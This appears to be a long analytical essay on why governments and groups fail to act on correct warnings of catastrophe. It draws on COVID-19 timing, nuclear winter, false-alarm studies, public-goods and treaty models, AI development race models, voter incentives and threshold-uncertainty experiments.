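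The British and German governments both decided in 1971, on scientific advice, to reduce lead in petrol. Germany reached a limit of 0.15 grams per litre in 1976, but Britain postponed its reductions and did not choose that limit until 1981. Britain did not lag because its officials heard the advice later. In a contribution to Needleman and Gee's chapter, Nigel Haigh suggests that the slower pace may have had something to do with Britain having Europe's largest factory for lead additives.

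### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 health authorities in Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. A Chinese government expert confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and on 24 January *The Lancet* published descriptions of the illness and its spread within a family. The United States declared a public health emergency a week later. But *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic*, a modelling study, dates firm measures to 13 March in the United States, when the president declared a national emergency, and to 20 March in Britain.

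By these dates, the longest American delay came after officials had accepted the threat in January. But if they thought then that they faced a foreign outbreak that travel restrictions could keep out, they had not yet recognised the danger, and their acceptance should be dated to March. The longest delay would then be the 49 days between experts recognising the threat and officials accepting it.

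Six weeks is a short delay compared with the one over asbestos, but COVID-19 infections were multiplying. In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, Jonas Dehning and colleagues estimated that Germany's outbreak had a spreading rate of 0.41 a day and a recovery rate of 0.12 before restrictions, so infections grew at a net rate of 0.29 a day. At that rate, infections double about every 2.4 days, and one infection would become nearly 200,000 in six weeks if nothing slowed the virus.

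In models of actual outbreaks, the timing of the response has a similarly large effect. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes a model of China's epidemic in which acting five days earlier would have limited cases to 40,991 by the end of April, while acting five days later would have led to 351,874.

The best-known American estimate comes from Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman at Columbia University. They modelled infections within and between US counties, using reported cases, deaths and data on people's movements from 15 March to 3 May 2020, then reran the model with the same reductions in transmission starting earlier. In a May 2020 preprint, they estimated that starting one week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, and starting two weeks earlier about 54,000.

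The estimate's main assumption is that people would have changed their behaviour just as much if the government had asked them sooner. That is doubtful, because many Americans stayed at home after seeing what was happening in Italy and New York. A government that had acted on 6 March might have faced more resistance and achieved less. The estimate also stops on 3 May, so it cannot separate the deaths that an earlier response would have prevented from those it would only have postponed.

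*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found a weaker relationship. When the researchers treated the date of an order as a continuous variable, a later order was associated with a delay of only about one day in the peak of cases and deaths. Places that acted especially late showed a strong effect. But the study measured when the peak came, which is a poor guide to how many people died, so it does little to weaken the conclusion that a week mattered. It is still a reason to distrust any precise estimate of lives saved.

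### Two dangers from the same weapons

Before they tested a bomb, the makers of the first nuclear weapons examined one way it might cause human extinction. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this would not happen.

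The calculation compares the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger, the reaction dies out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set this out in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They found that losses exceeded gains even on assumptions chosen to favour ignition, though they still thought more work desirable. The report came a year after the first test in July 1945, but the physicists had done the essential work before the test.

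Nobody described nuclear winter clearly until 1982, 37 years after the first nuclear explosions. That year Paul Crutzen and John Birks warned that smoke from fires after a nuclear war could block out sunlight. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues modelled the effect on climate and named it nuclear winter. In their account, burning cities send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot absorbs sunlight, so the ground cools and harvests fail, even in countries that were not bombed. By 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads.

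In 1985 the US National Research Council judged serious climatic effects from nuclear war a clear possibility but stressed how uncertain they were. The Pentagon acknowledged the possibility in a report to Congress that year but proposed no policy change in response. Arsenals have shrunk greatly since 1986, but mainly because of arms control and the end of the Cold War, so the table lists no action aimed at nuclear winter. The response window remains open only because no large nuclear war has happened.

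Scientists still dispute how severely a nuclear war would cool the climate. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model and argued that the cooling would be much milder than first estimated. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found severe cooling that lasted for years. Much of the disagreement is now about how much of a city would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how high the soot would rise. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos led by Jon Reisner simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause lasting cooling. Robock and others replied that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn.

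The weapons programme examined atmospheric ignition early because it was a question in nuclear physics, which Teller and Bethe worked on every day, and because wrongly ruling it out would have killed them along with everyone else. The programme overlooked smoke for a long time because foreseeing nuclear winter meant combining knowledge of city fires, soot and climate, none of which was the bomb designers' subject. The sociologist Lynn Eden shows in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that American war planners calculated damage from blast but for decades left out damage from fire, so they had little reason to ask about the smoke.

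Even an early check can be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. A comparable error in calculating whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere might have caused human extinction.

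### How many alarms were false?

These cases are a biased sample, so they don't show that governments should act on every warning. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes its predecessor as a history of "a selection of" hazards, and in every case in that first volume, a warning proved right and nobody acted in time. Suppose regulators received 1,000 warnings over a century and 50 were correct. A book about ignored warnings that came true would take all its cases from those 50, and it would look the same if those 50 had been among 100,000 warnings.

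The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then searched the literature for alleged false alarms. Two of the three reported the results again in the agency's second volume.

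As Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, explain, they found 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Their list of cases divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
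| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. Four of the 88 alarms, or under 5%, were judged false, but only 28 were judged real. If we count only those 32 cases, 12.5% were false. If every undecided case proved harmless, the false alarms would rise to 36 of 88, or 41%.

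Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the researchers were too quick to call risks real. He objects that they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. They also required strong evidence of safety to call an alarm false, but only a hazard and some exposure to it to call a risk real. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Their study shows that critics often called an alarm false without good evidence. It does not support their broader claim that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, because they never counted the missed dangers.

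The study also counts only regulatory false alarms, so it does not measure how often warnings in general are wrong. The scare over the MMR vaccine and autism, for example, does not count because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. Researchers found no link in a series of large studies, but the scare still did harm because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

The swine flu epidemic predicted in 1976 never came, and the vaccination programme meant to prevent it may have harmed people. Early that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.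 By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $220 million, while the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, then under the alarm rule, counting only money, the programme was worth running if the chance of a pandemic was above about 6 to 10%. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was reasonable given what scientists knew. But one adviser suggested a cheaper option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The head of the government's disease control centre and a few colleagues rejected the idea during a break because they thought distribution would take too long, and the full committee never properly discussed it.

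To find out how often warnings are right, researchers would have to record them as people make them and follow every one, including those later forgotten. The agency's histories start from known harms, and Hansen and Tickner's list starts from complaints about overreaction. Combining the two would not produce a representative sample, because both leave out warnings that were followed by neither harm nor complaints.

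## Why does a recognised threat with a known remedy go unaddressed?

Governments can fail to act on a correct warning even when all of them believe it. Suppose ten countries face the same threat, and each can buy one unit of protection at a cost of 3. Each unit is worth 1 to every country, including those that bought none.

| Countries that contribute | Gain of each contributor | Gain of each non-contributor |
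|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 7 | – |

If all ten countries contribute, each pays 3 and receives 10, a gain of 7. But whatever the others do, a country is 2 better off if it keeps its money, because its own unit costs 3 and returns only 1 to it. If the other nine pay, the tenth gains 7 by joining them and 9 by staying out. All ten reason this way, so none of them pays and each ends up with 0 instead of 7.

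Economists call this kind of protection a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. No country in the example has misjudged the threat, so more research would not help. Higher stakes would not necessarily help either, because if every number were multiplied by a million, each country would still get back only a third of what it pays.

### Three kinds of protection

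In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how countries' contributions combine. The example above is a case of total effort, in which every contribution adds to the protection. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions work this way.

Other goods depend on the weakest link. Eradicating a disease is the standard example, because it can spread again from any country where it survives. Suppose protection is worth 10 to each of ten countries if all of them pay 3, and nothing if any country doesn't. A country that stays out loses the protection along with everyone else, so it has no reason to free-ride. But it may still fear paying for nothing. If it thinks each of the other nine will independently pay with probability *p*, contributing is worthwhile only if 10 × *p*^9 is greater than 3, which means *p* must be above about 87%. Modest doubts about each partner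 are therefore enough to stop every country from contributing. The weakest link may also be willing but too poor to pay, in which case it would be in the richer countries' interest to pay its share.

A third kind of good depends on the single best effort. A country that deflects an asteroid protects the whole world, and it has good reason to act alone if it values its own survival more than the cost of the rocket. Barrett expects these goods to be the easiest to supply, although two capable countries might each wait for the other to pay.

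A single threat can involve all three. In a pandemic, one laboratory's vaccine can serve everyone, while a dangerous pathogen may escape from the laboratory with the worst safety. So it makes little sense to ask whether countries can cooperate against pandemics in general.

### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

Countries that see the free-riding problem can sign a treaty, but no world government will make them keep it. The treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett worked out how large such a treaty could be in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). A simple version of his reasoning applies to the ten countries, if we assume that the members do whatever is best for them as a group:

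- With three members, each would pay 3 and receive 3, so they do not bother.
- With four, each gains 1. If one left, the other three would give up and it would gain nothing, so it stays.
- With five, each gains 2. If one left, the other four would carry on and it would gain 4, so it leaves.

The treaty settles at four members. Each gains 1, while the six outsiders gain 4 each, and the total gain is 28 out of a possible 70. Changing the cost of a contribution gives a discouraging pattern:

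| Cost of contributing | Gain per country if all ten contribute | Members of the treaty | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 70% |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 100% |

Every country joins an agreement when there is hardly anything to gain from it. When protection is cheap and valuable, a few countries are willing to provide it themselves, so the rest can safely leave it to them.

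In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett showed that countries can sometimes get everyone to join by asking less of each. A smaller obligation is less tempting to escape, so a milder threat is enough to enforce it. Such a shallow treaty may still achieve more than a demanding one with few members. If all ten countries did half the full amount, at half the cost, the total gain would be 35, compared with 28 if only four did the full amount.

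The model leaves out most of what diplomats do to hold a treaty together. Barrett recommends changing the incentives, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay out. In the original example, a full member gains 7 and a country that leaves gains 9, so any penalty above 2 would keep all ten in. But the members would have to be willing to impose the penalty, and trade restrictions usually hurt both sides. Some real treaties have done much better than the model predicts, as later cases show.

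### Races

Restraint is harder still when the dangerous activity rewards whoever finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and notes that the model also fits other technological races.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

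Suppose there are *n* teams, all equally cautious, and none knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, so it gains ε × *se*/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

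Teams go on cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (µ) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely here. A high µ makes it less likely, because teams then differ so much in ability that cutting corners rarely changes who wins. The two hostile teams in the first row each get an average payoff of 0.25 by racing. If they agreed on complete safety, each would win half the time and average 0.5.

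Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can increase the danger. The two teams in the last row take full precautions when they know nothing about their capabilities. By the paper's formulas, the probability of disaster rises to 33% if each team learns its own capability and to about 42% if each learns both. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to skimp on safety than one that knows it has a comfortable lead. In the model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, but knowing everyone's can be safer than knowing only their own when enmity is low and capability matters little.

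These percentages depend on simplified assumptions, such as each team choosing its level of safety only once, so they are not forecasts. But the teams know exactly how dangerous their own shortcuts are and take them anyway, which makes this a very pure case of coordination failure.

### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Fear of disaster still restrains these teams somewhat. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which a larger disaster does not deter anyone at all. Two players can each deploy a powerful AI at a cost of *I*. It works safely with probability π, creating a prize worth *V*, of which the player who comes second gets a share, *S*. If it fails, both players lose *D*. Their average payoffs are:

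- moving first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The term (1 − π)*D* appears in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The advantage of moving first is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. A player will therefore want to go first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is.

To see this in numbers, let the prize be 100, the cost 10 and the chance of success 80%, with nothing for second place:

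| Loss to each player in a disaster | Moving first | Coming second | Advantage of moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

Both players expect to lose heavily, and both would get 0 if nobody deployed. Yet each prefers to go first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. When *D* is 1,000, it runs from 12.5, where moving first becomes better than coming second, to 262.5, where moving first becomes profitable in its own right. When *D* is 10,000, it extends to 2,512.5. (Tan's May 2026 draft gets a sign wrong in the proof that the region widens, but its formulas for the two ends of the region are correct.)

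If this is right, convincing both players that the disaster would be ten times worse would achieve nothing, and convincing them that it was more likely would help only a little. If π fell from 80% to 20%, the advantage of moving first would shrink from 70 to 10, but only because the prize would be less likely.

The result depends on several assumptions. The winner takes nearly everything, both players lose equally in a disaster, and the rival's system is exactly as safe as one's own. The calculation also treats it as certain that the rival will deploy if one holds back. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way, but it does most of the work. Suppose the rival would deploy only with probability *q*, and that otherwise nothing happens. With nothing for second place, moving first is then better than waiting only if:

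π*V* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*

If the rival is certain to deploy (*q* = 1), the right-hand side is zero and the size of the disaster, *D*, drops out, as Tan says. But *D* matters a great deal if the rival might hold back. In the example with a loss of 1,000, a player should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 65%. With a loss of 10,000, that threshold rises to 96.5%.

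Tan contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. In that case *q* is zero, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players choose whether to race, and mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one side's restraint could still affect the other. The AI race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of the danger. Tan considers this consistent with the suicide region, but the race would also have sped up if the people in charge had simply not believed the warnings.

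The shared loss also matters again when players disagree about safety. Suppose one player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. With a loss of 1,000, the advantage of moving first rises from 70 to 170, and with a loss of 10,000 it rises to 1,070, so such a player hurries more as it fears the disaster more. If both players believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. This is a failure of recognition, which an independent test of both systems might correct. With a loss of 1,000, a player who accepted that its own system was 70% likely to be safe and its rival's 80% would do better to wait.

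Tan suggests making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or sharing the prize so that coming second is less of a defeat. In the example where each player loses 1,000, deployment benefits the two players combined only if the prize is above 512.5. If the prize is smaller, a liability of 2,000 would stop either player from deploying, as would a promise to give about 49% of the prize to whoever came second.

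Neither liability nor a promise to share the prize would be easy to arrange. Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, and in practice a firm can pay only what it owns. Tan replies that the threat of liability can still deter developers, because they cannot know in advance whether a failure would kill everyone or only do a great deal of harm. This is reasonable for firms in a country with working courts, but rival governments have no comparable court. Similarly, a winner powerful enough to dominate everyone else could break its promise to share the prize.

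### A country that would gain by acting alone

Free-riding explains inaction only if a country's own benefit from acting is smaller than its cost. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that for the United States the benefit is often larger. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe (an event that kills at least 5 billion people) in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

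They then value this reduction much as American agencies value road safety:

1. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. Reducing its probability by 0.1 points therefore reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
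4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is still well above the cost, although the calculation counts only American lives and gives no weight to whether future generations exist. About $517 billion of the benefit would go to Americans alive today. With assumptions they consider more realistic, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

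Their weakest figure is the reduction in risk, which they do not derive from evidence about the individual measures. They say it seems plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in one in a thousand versions of the next decade, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme would stop being worthwhile if the reduction were less than about 0.06 percentage points, so the margin for error is modest. The case for preventing pandemics is firmer because it can draw on experience. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so reducing the annual risk of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth about $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

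Some of the proposals also need other countries' consent. The United States can't bring a nuclear test ban into force or restore an arms treaty with Russia by itself, though it could buy protective equipment and develop vaccines without their agreement.

Shulman and Thornley also give an example that does require cooperation. If a measure cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by the same 0.1 points, the $646 billion benefit would not justify the United States paying for it alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and all come out ahead. This is the ten-country problem again, and small countries face it at much lower costs. By the same method, a country of five million people would gain only about $10 billion from the $400 billion programme, so it would have good reason to leave the programme to others. A failure to coordinate between states can explain why Denmark does not pay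 for a worldwide defence against pandemics, but not why the United States neglects measures that would repay their cost at home.

### Do voters want prevention?

Elections offer one explanation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares county votes in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters in the three years before each election. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. It adjusts for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election, to avoid mistaking a county's usual politics for an effect of spending.

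Voters rewarded spending on relief, but the researchers detected no reward for spending on preparedness. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 a head increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Based on the standard errors, the same increase in preparedness spending would have changed that share by between a loss of about 0.6 points and a gain of about 0.1, so an effect as large as that of relief is very unlikely.

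Yet preparedness was a much better investment than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in the long run. The four-year estimate has a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13, and it is an average, so an additional dollar might prevent less. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. Between the first and last of the five elections, preparedness spending fell from 28 cents to 5 cents for every dollar of relief.

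The study also examined why voters did not reward preparedness spending. Spending in the year before an election made little difference, though it should have counted for more than earlier spending if voters simply had short memories. Larger preparedness projects, which ought to be easier to notice, did no better than small ones. The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris. Since only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, the study can't show whether voters would have rewarded it in that form.

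*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found that the public does want prevention when asked directly. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% said the government should give prevention priority over relief, and 20% said relief should come first. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The pandemic may have influenced these answers, but a second survey in 2023 found much the same preference, with somewhat less support for extra spending.

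Gilens and colleagues then asked participants about imaginary governors seeking re-election who had either raised disaster spending, through higher taxes and cuts elsewhere, or declined to do so. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. Because people can be more generous in a survey than at the polls, the researchers also looked at real votes. Since 1990, legislatures had put 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness on general election ballots. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on those ballots over a similar period. Eleven referendums are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, but the results make general hostility to it unlikely.

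The two studies may differ because voters had different information. Participants in the survey read what each governor had done, and voters in a referendum see the preparedness project on the ballot paper. A voter in a presidential election usually hears about relief on the news but may never learn that a levee was strengthened. People can therefore want prevention and still fail to reward it. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

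Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, offers tentative evidence that publicity could help. It paid for highly visible preparedness work with businesses and local leaders in 57 communities. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in the counties involved than elsewhere. They warn that other differences between the counties might explain the gap.

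### Is this a coordination failure?

If the actors are countries, the neglect of preparedness in the United States is not a coordination failure, because the federal government could build flood defences without a treaty. Like the Tasmanian government in dealing with foxes, it was a single decision-maker, and it chose to spend its money on something else.

If the actors are voters, the name fits better. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, draws on established game theory to list five conditions for a coordination failure:

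1. There are several independent actors.
2. Each chooses between two courses, one of which harms the others.
3. The harmful course pays each actor more, whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if nobody took it.
5. It is difficult to enforce restraint.

Learning about the disaster budget meets all five of Dasdan's conditions. A voter who spends an evening studying it loses that evening and has almost no chance of changing the result of an election with 100 million voters. Each voter therefore does better to remain ignorant, though all would benefit if enough of them paid attention. But Dasdan's conditions are too strict as a general definition. They exclude the weakest-link case because each country in it would gladly contribute if it trusted the others to do so. All ten countries can still end up unprotected in that case.

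Politicians' interests can also conflict with the public's, as those of Diamond's logging companies do. A president who pays for flood defences loses political support now, while a successor may get the benefit, and nobody sees the flood that was prevented. The president could therefore lose by doing what is best for the public.

Most underspending by a large country on its own protection is therefore better described as a failure of political incentives than as a coordination failure. This description also suggests more useful remedies, such as publicising preparedness work or putting it to a direct vote. Calling the problem a coordination failure gives governments an excuse, because a minister who blames other countries for free-riding may be neglecting measures that would pay for themselves at home.

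## How does doubt about a threat affect cooperation against it?

Unlike the countries in the models above, real governments often do not know how much protection they need. This uncertainty alone can stop them from cooperating.

Suppose ten countries can each contribute to a common defence at a cost of 3, and each will lose 20 if the defence is too weak. The catastrophe threshold here is the minimum number of contributions needed to prevent disaster. If everyone knows that the minimum is ten, a country that trusts the other nine to pay should pay as well, because paying 3 is much better than losing 20. No country has a reason to free-ride, but mistrust can still ruin the agreement, as in Barrett's weakest-link case.

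Now suppose the minimum is equally likely to be any number from one to ten. Each contribution lowers the chance of disaster by a tenth, which is worth 2 to the country that makes it. It still costs 3, so every country does better to keep its money, whatever the others do. Nobody pays, and each country loses 20, though they could all have been safe for 3 each. Cooperation fails even though the task is now easier, requiring only five and a half contributions on average, because a country that drops out when the other nine pay will still avoid disaster nine times in ten.

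Other kinds of doubt reduce cooperation less. If the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 30, it still averages 20, so the case for contributing hardly changes. If countries are unsure whether the threat is real, contributing to a defence that needs all ten is worthwhile as long as they put the chance above 15% (a contribution of 3 divided by an average loss of 20).

Doubt about the threat and doubt about the threshold make each other worse, however. Let *q* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss, *c* the cost of contributing and *k* the number of equally likely minimums, of which the highest is ten. If the other nine countries contribute, the tenth should join them when:

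*q* × *L* / *k* > *c*

| Contributions that might be necessary | Value of the tenth contribution to its giver, if the threat is real | How sure a country must be that the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 15% |
| 8 to 10 | 6.7 | 45% |
| 5 to 10 | 3.3 | 90% |
| 4 to 10 | 2.9 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 1 to 10 | 2 | Even certainty is not enough |

Slow recognition can therefore cause coordination to fail. In the third row, governments that are 60% sure of the threat could not sustain an agreement, though governments that are 95% sure could.

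A larger loss makes cooperation easier. If each country stood to lose 31 instead of 20, contributing would be in its interest even in the last row. Barrett writes that when avoiding a disaster is worth enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement". The enormous losses involved in existential threats should therefore help, but governments act on their own estimate of the loss, and the neglect of cheap protection in the United States suggests that this estimate is often much too low.

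### Experiments with a shared loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested whether groups would reach a shared target if missing it would hurt every member. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later reran the game, describes the rules. Six people each received €40 and in each of ten rounds put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept what they had left. If it did not, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the version of the game. Most groups missed the target, and even when the loss was 90% likely, only about half reached it.

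Some of these groups were right not to pay. If every member paid an equal €20 share of the target, each had €20 left. If nobody paid, each would keep €4 on average when the loss was 90% likely, €20 when it was 50% likely and €36 when it was 10% likely. At 10%, members were therefore better off keeping their money. Only at 90% was missing the target clearly a coordination failure. A society that mistook a 90% risk for a 10% risk would refuse to pay because it would wrongly conclude that paying wasn't worthwhile.

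Unlike Milinski's players, those in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) could pledge an amount before they paid. They could also propose a target for the group, but neither the pledge nor the target was binding. The players were 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, each member lost a further sum.

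| Chips required | Loss if the group fell short | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold severely damaged it. When the threshold was uncertain, each expensive chip a group bought beyond its first 100 lowered the risk of loss by one percentage point. The chip cost €1 but was worth only 20 cents to its buyer, 15 cents from the lower risk of losing €15 plus the usual 5 cents. It was worth €2 to the group. If all ten students had bought every chip, each would have gone home with €30, compared with €16 if none had bought any.

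Sixteen of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold contributed no more than 100 chips, so they were certain to lose. A group could reach 100 if each member spent €1 on ten cheap chips. The students had pledged much more than that, and slightly more on average than students in groups that knew the threshold, but roughly four in five contributed less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed did so because one member in each contributed far less.

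These results suggest that ambitious promises are not reliable evidence of cooperation. In the questionnaire afterwards, students who did not know the threshold said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Some avoided proposing 200, the safest target, because they thought a lower figure would be more believable.

### How much must a group know?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for how much doubt about the threshold is too much for cooperation. In their theory, the range of possible thresholds can be no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip to its buyer. In their game, this is €15 divided by €0.95, or about 16 chips.

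The behaviour of 500 students changed close to that point. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, a range of 10, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. When it lay between 140 and 160, a range of 20, every group failed. The results for a known threshold and for the widest range, 100 to 200, match those from 2012 exactly, probably because they come from the same groups, so they should not count as a replication.

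*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports an experiment in which every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. People facing a new threat are usually in this position, since nobody can say that every possible threshold is equally likely.

Governments may also learn more about a danger as it approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested how this affects cooperation with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in groups of six. Each player had $40 to contribute from over ten rounds, and would lose 90% of their remaining money if the group missed its target. Some groups knew that the target was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0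 and $240, and some of these groups received an unexpected warning in round six that narrowed the range.

| What the group knew about the target | Average total paid | Best total for the group | Chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | $107 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | $156 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | $132 | 61% |

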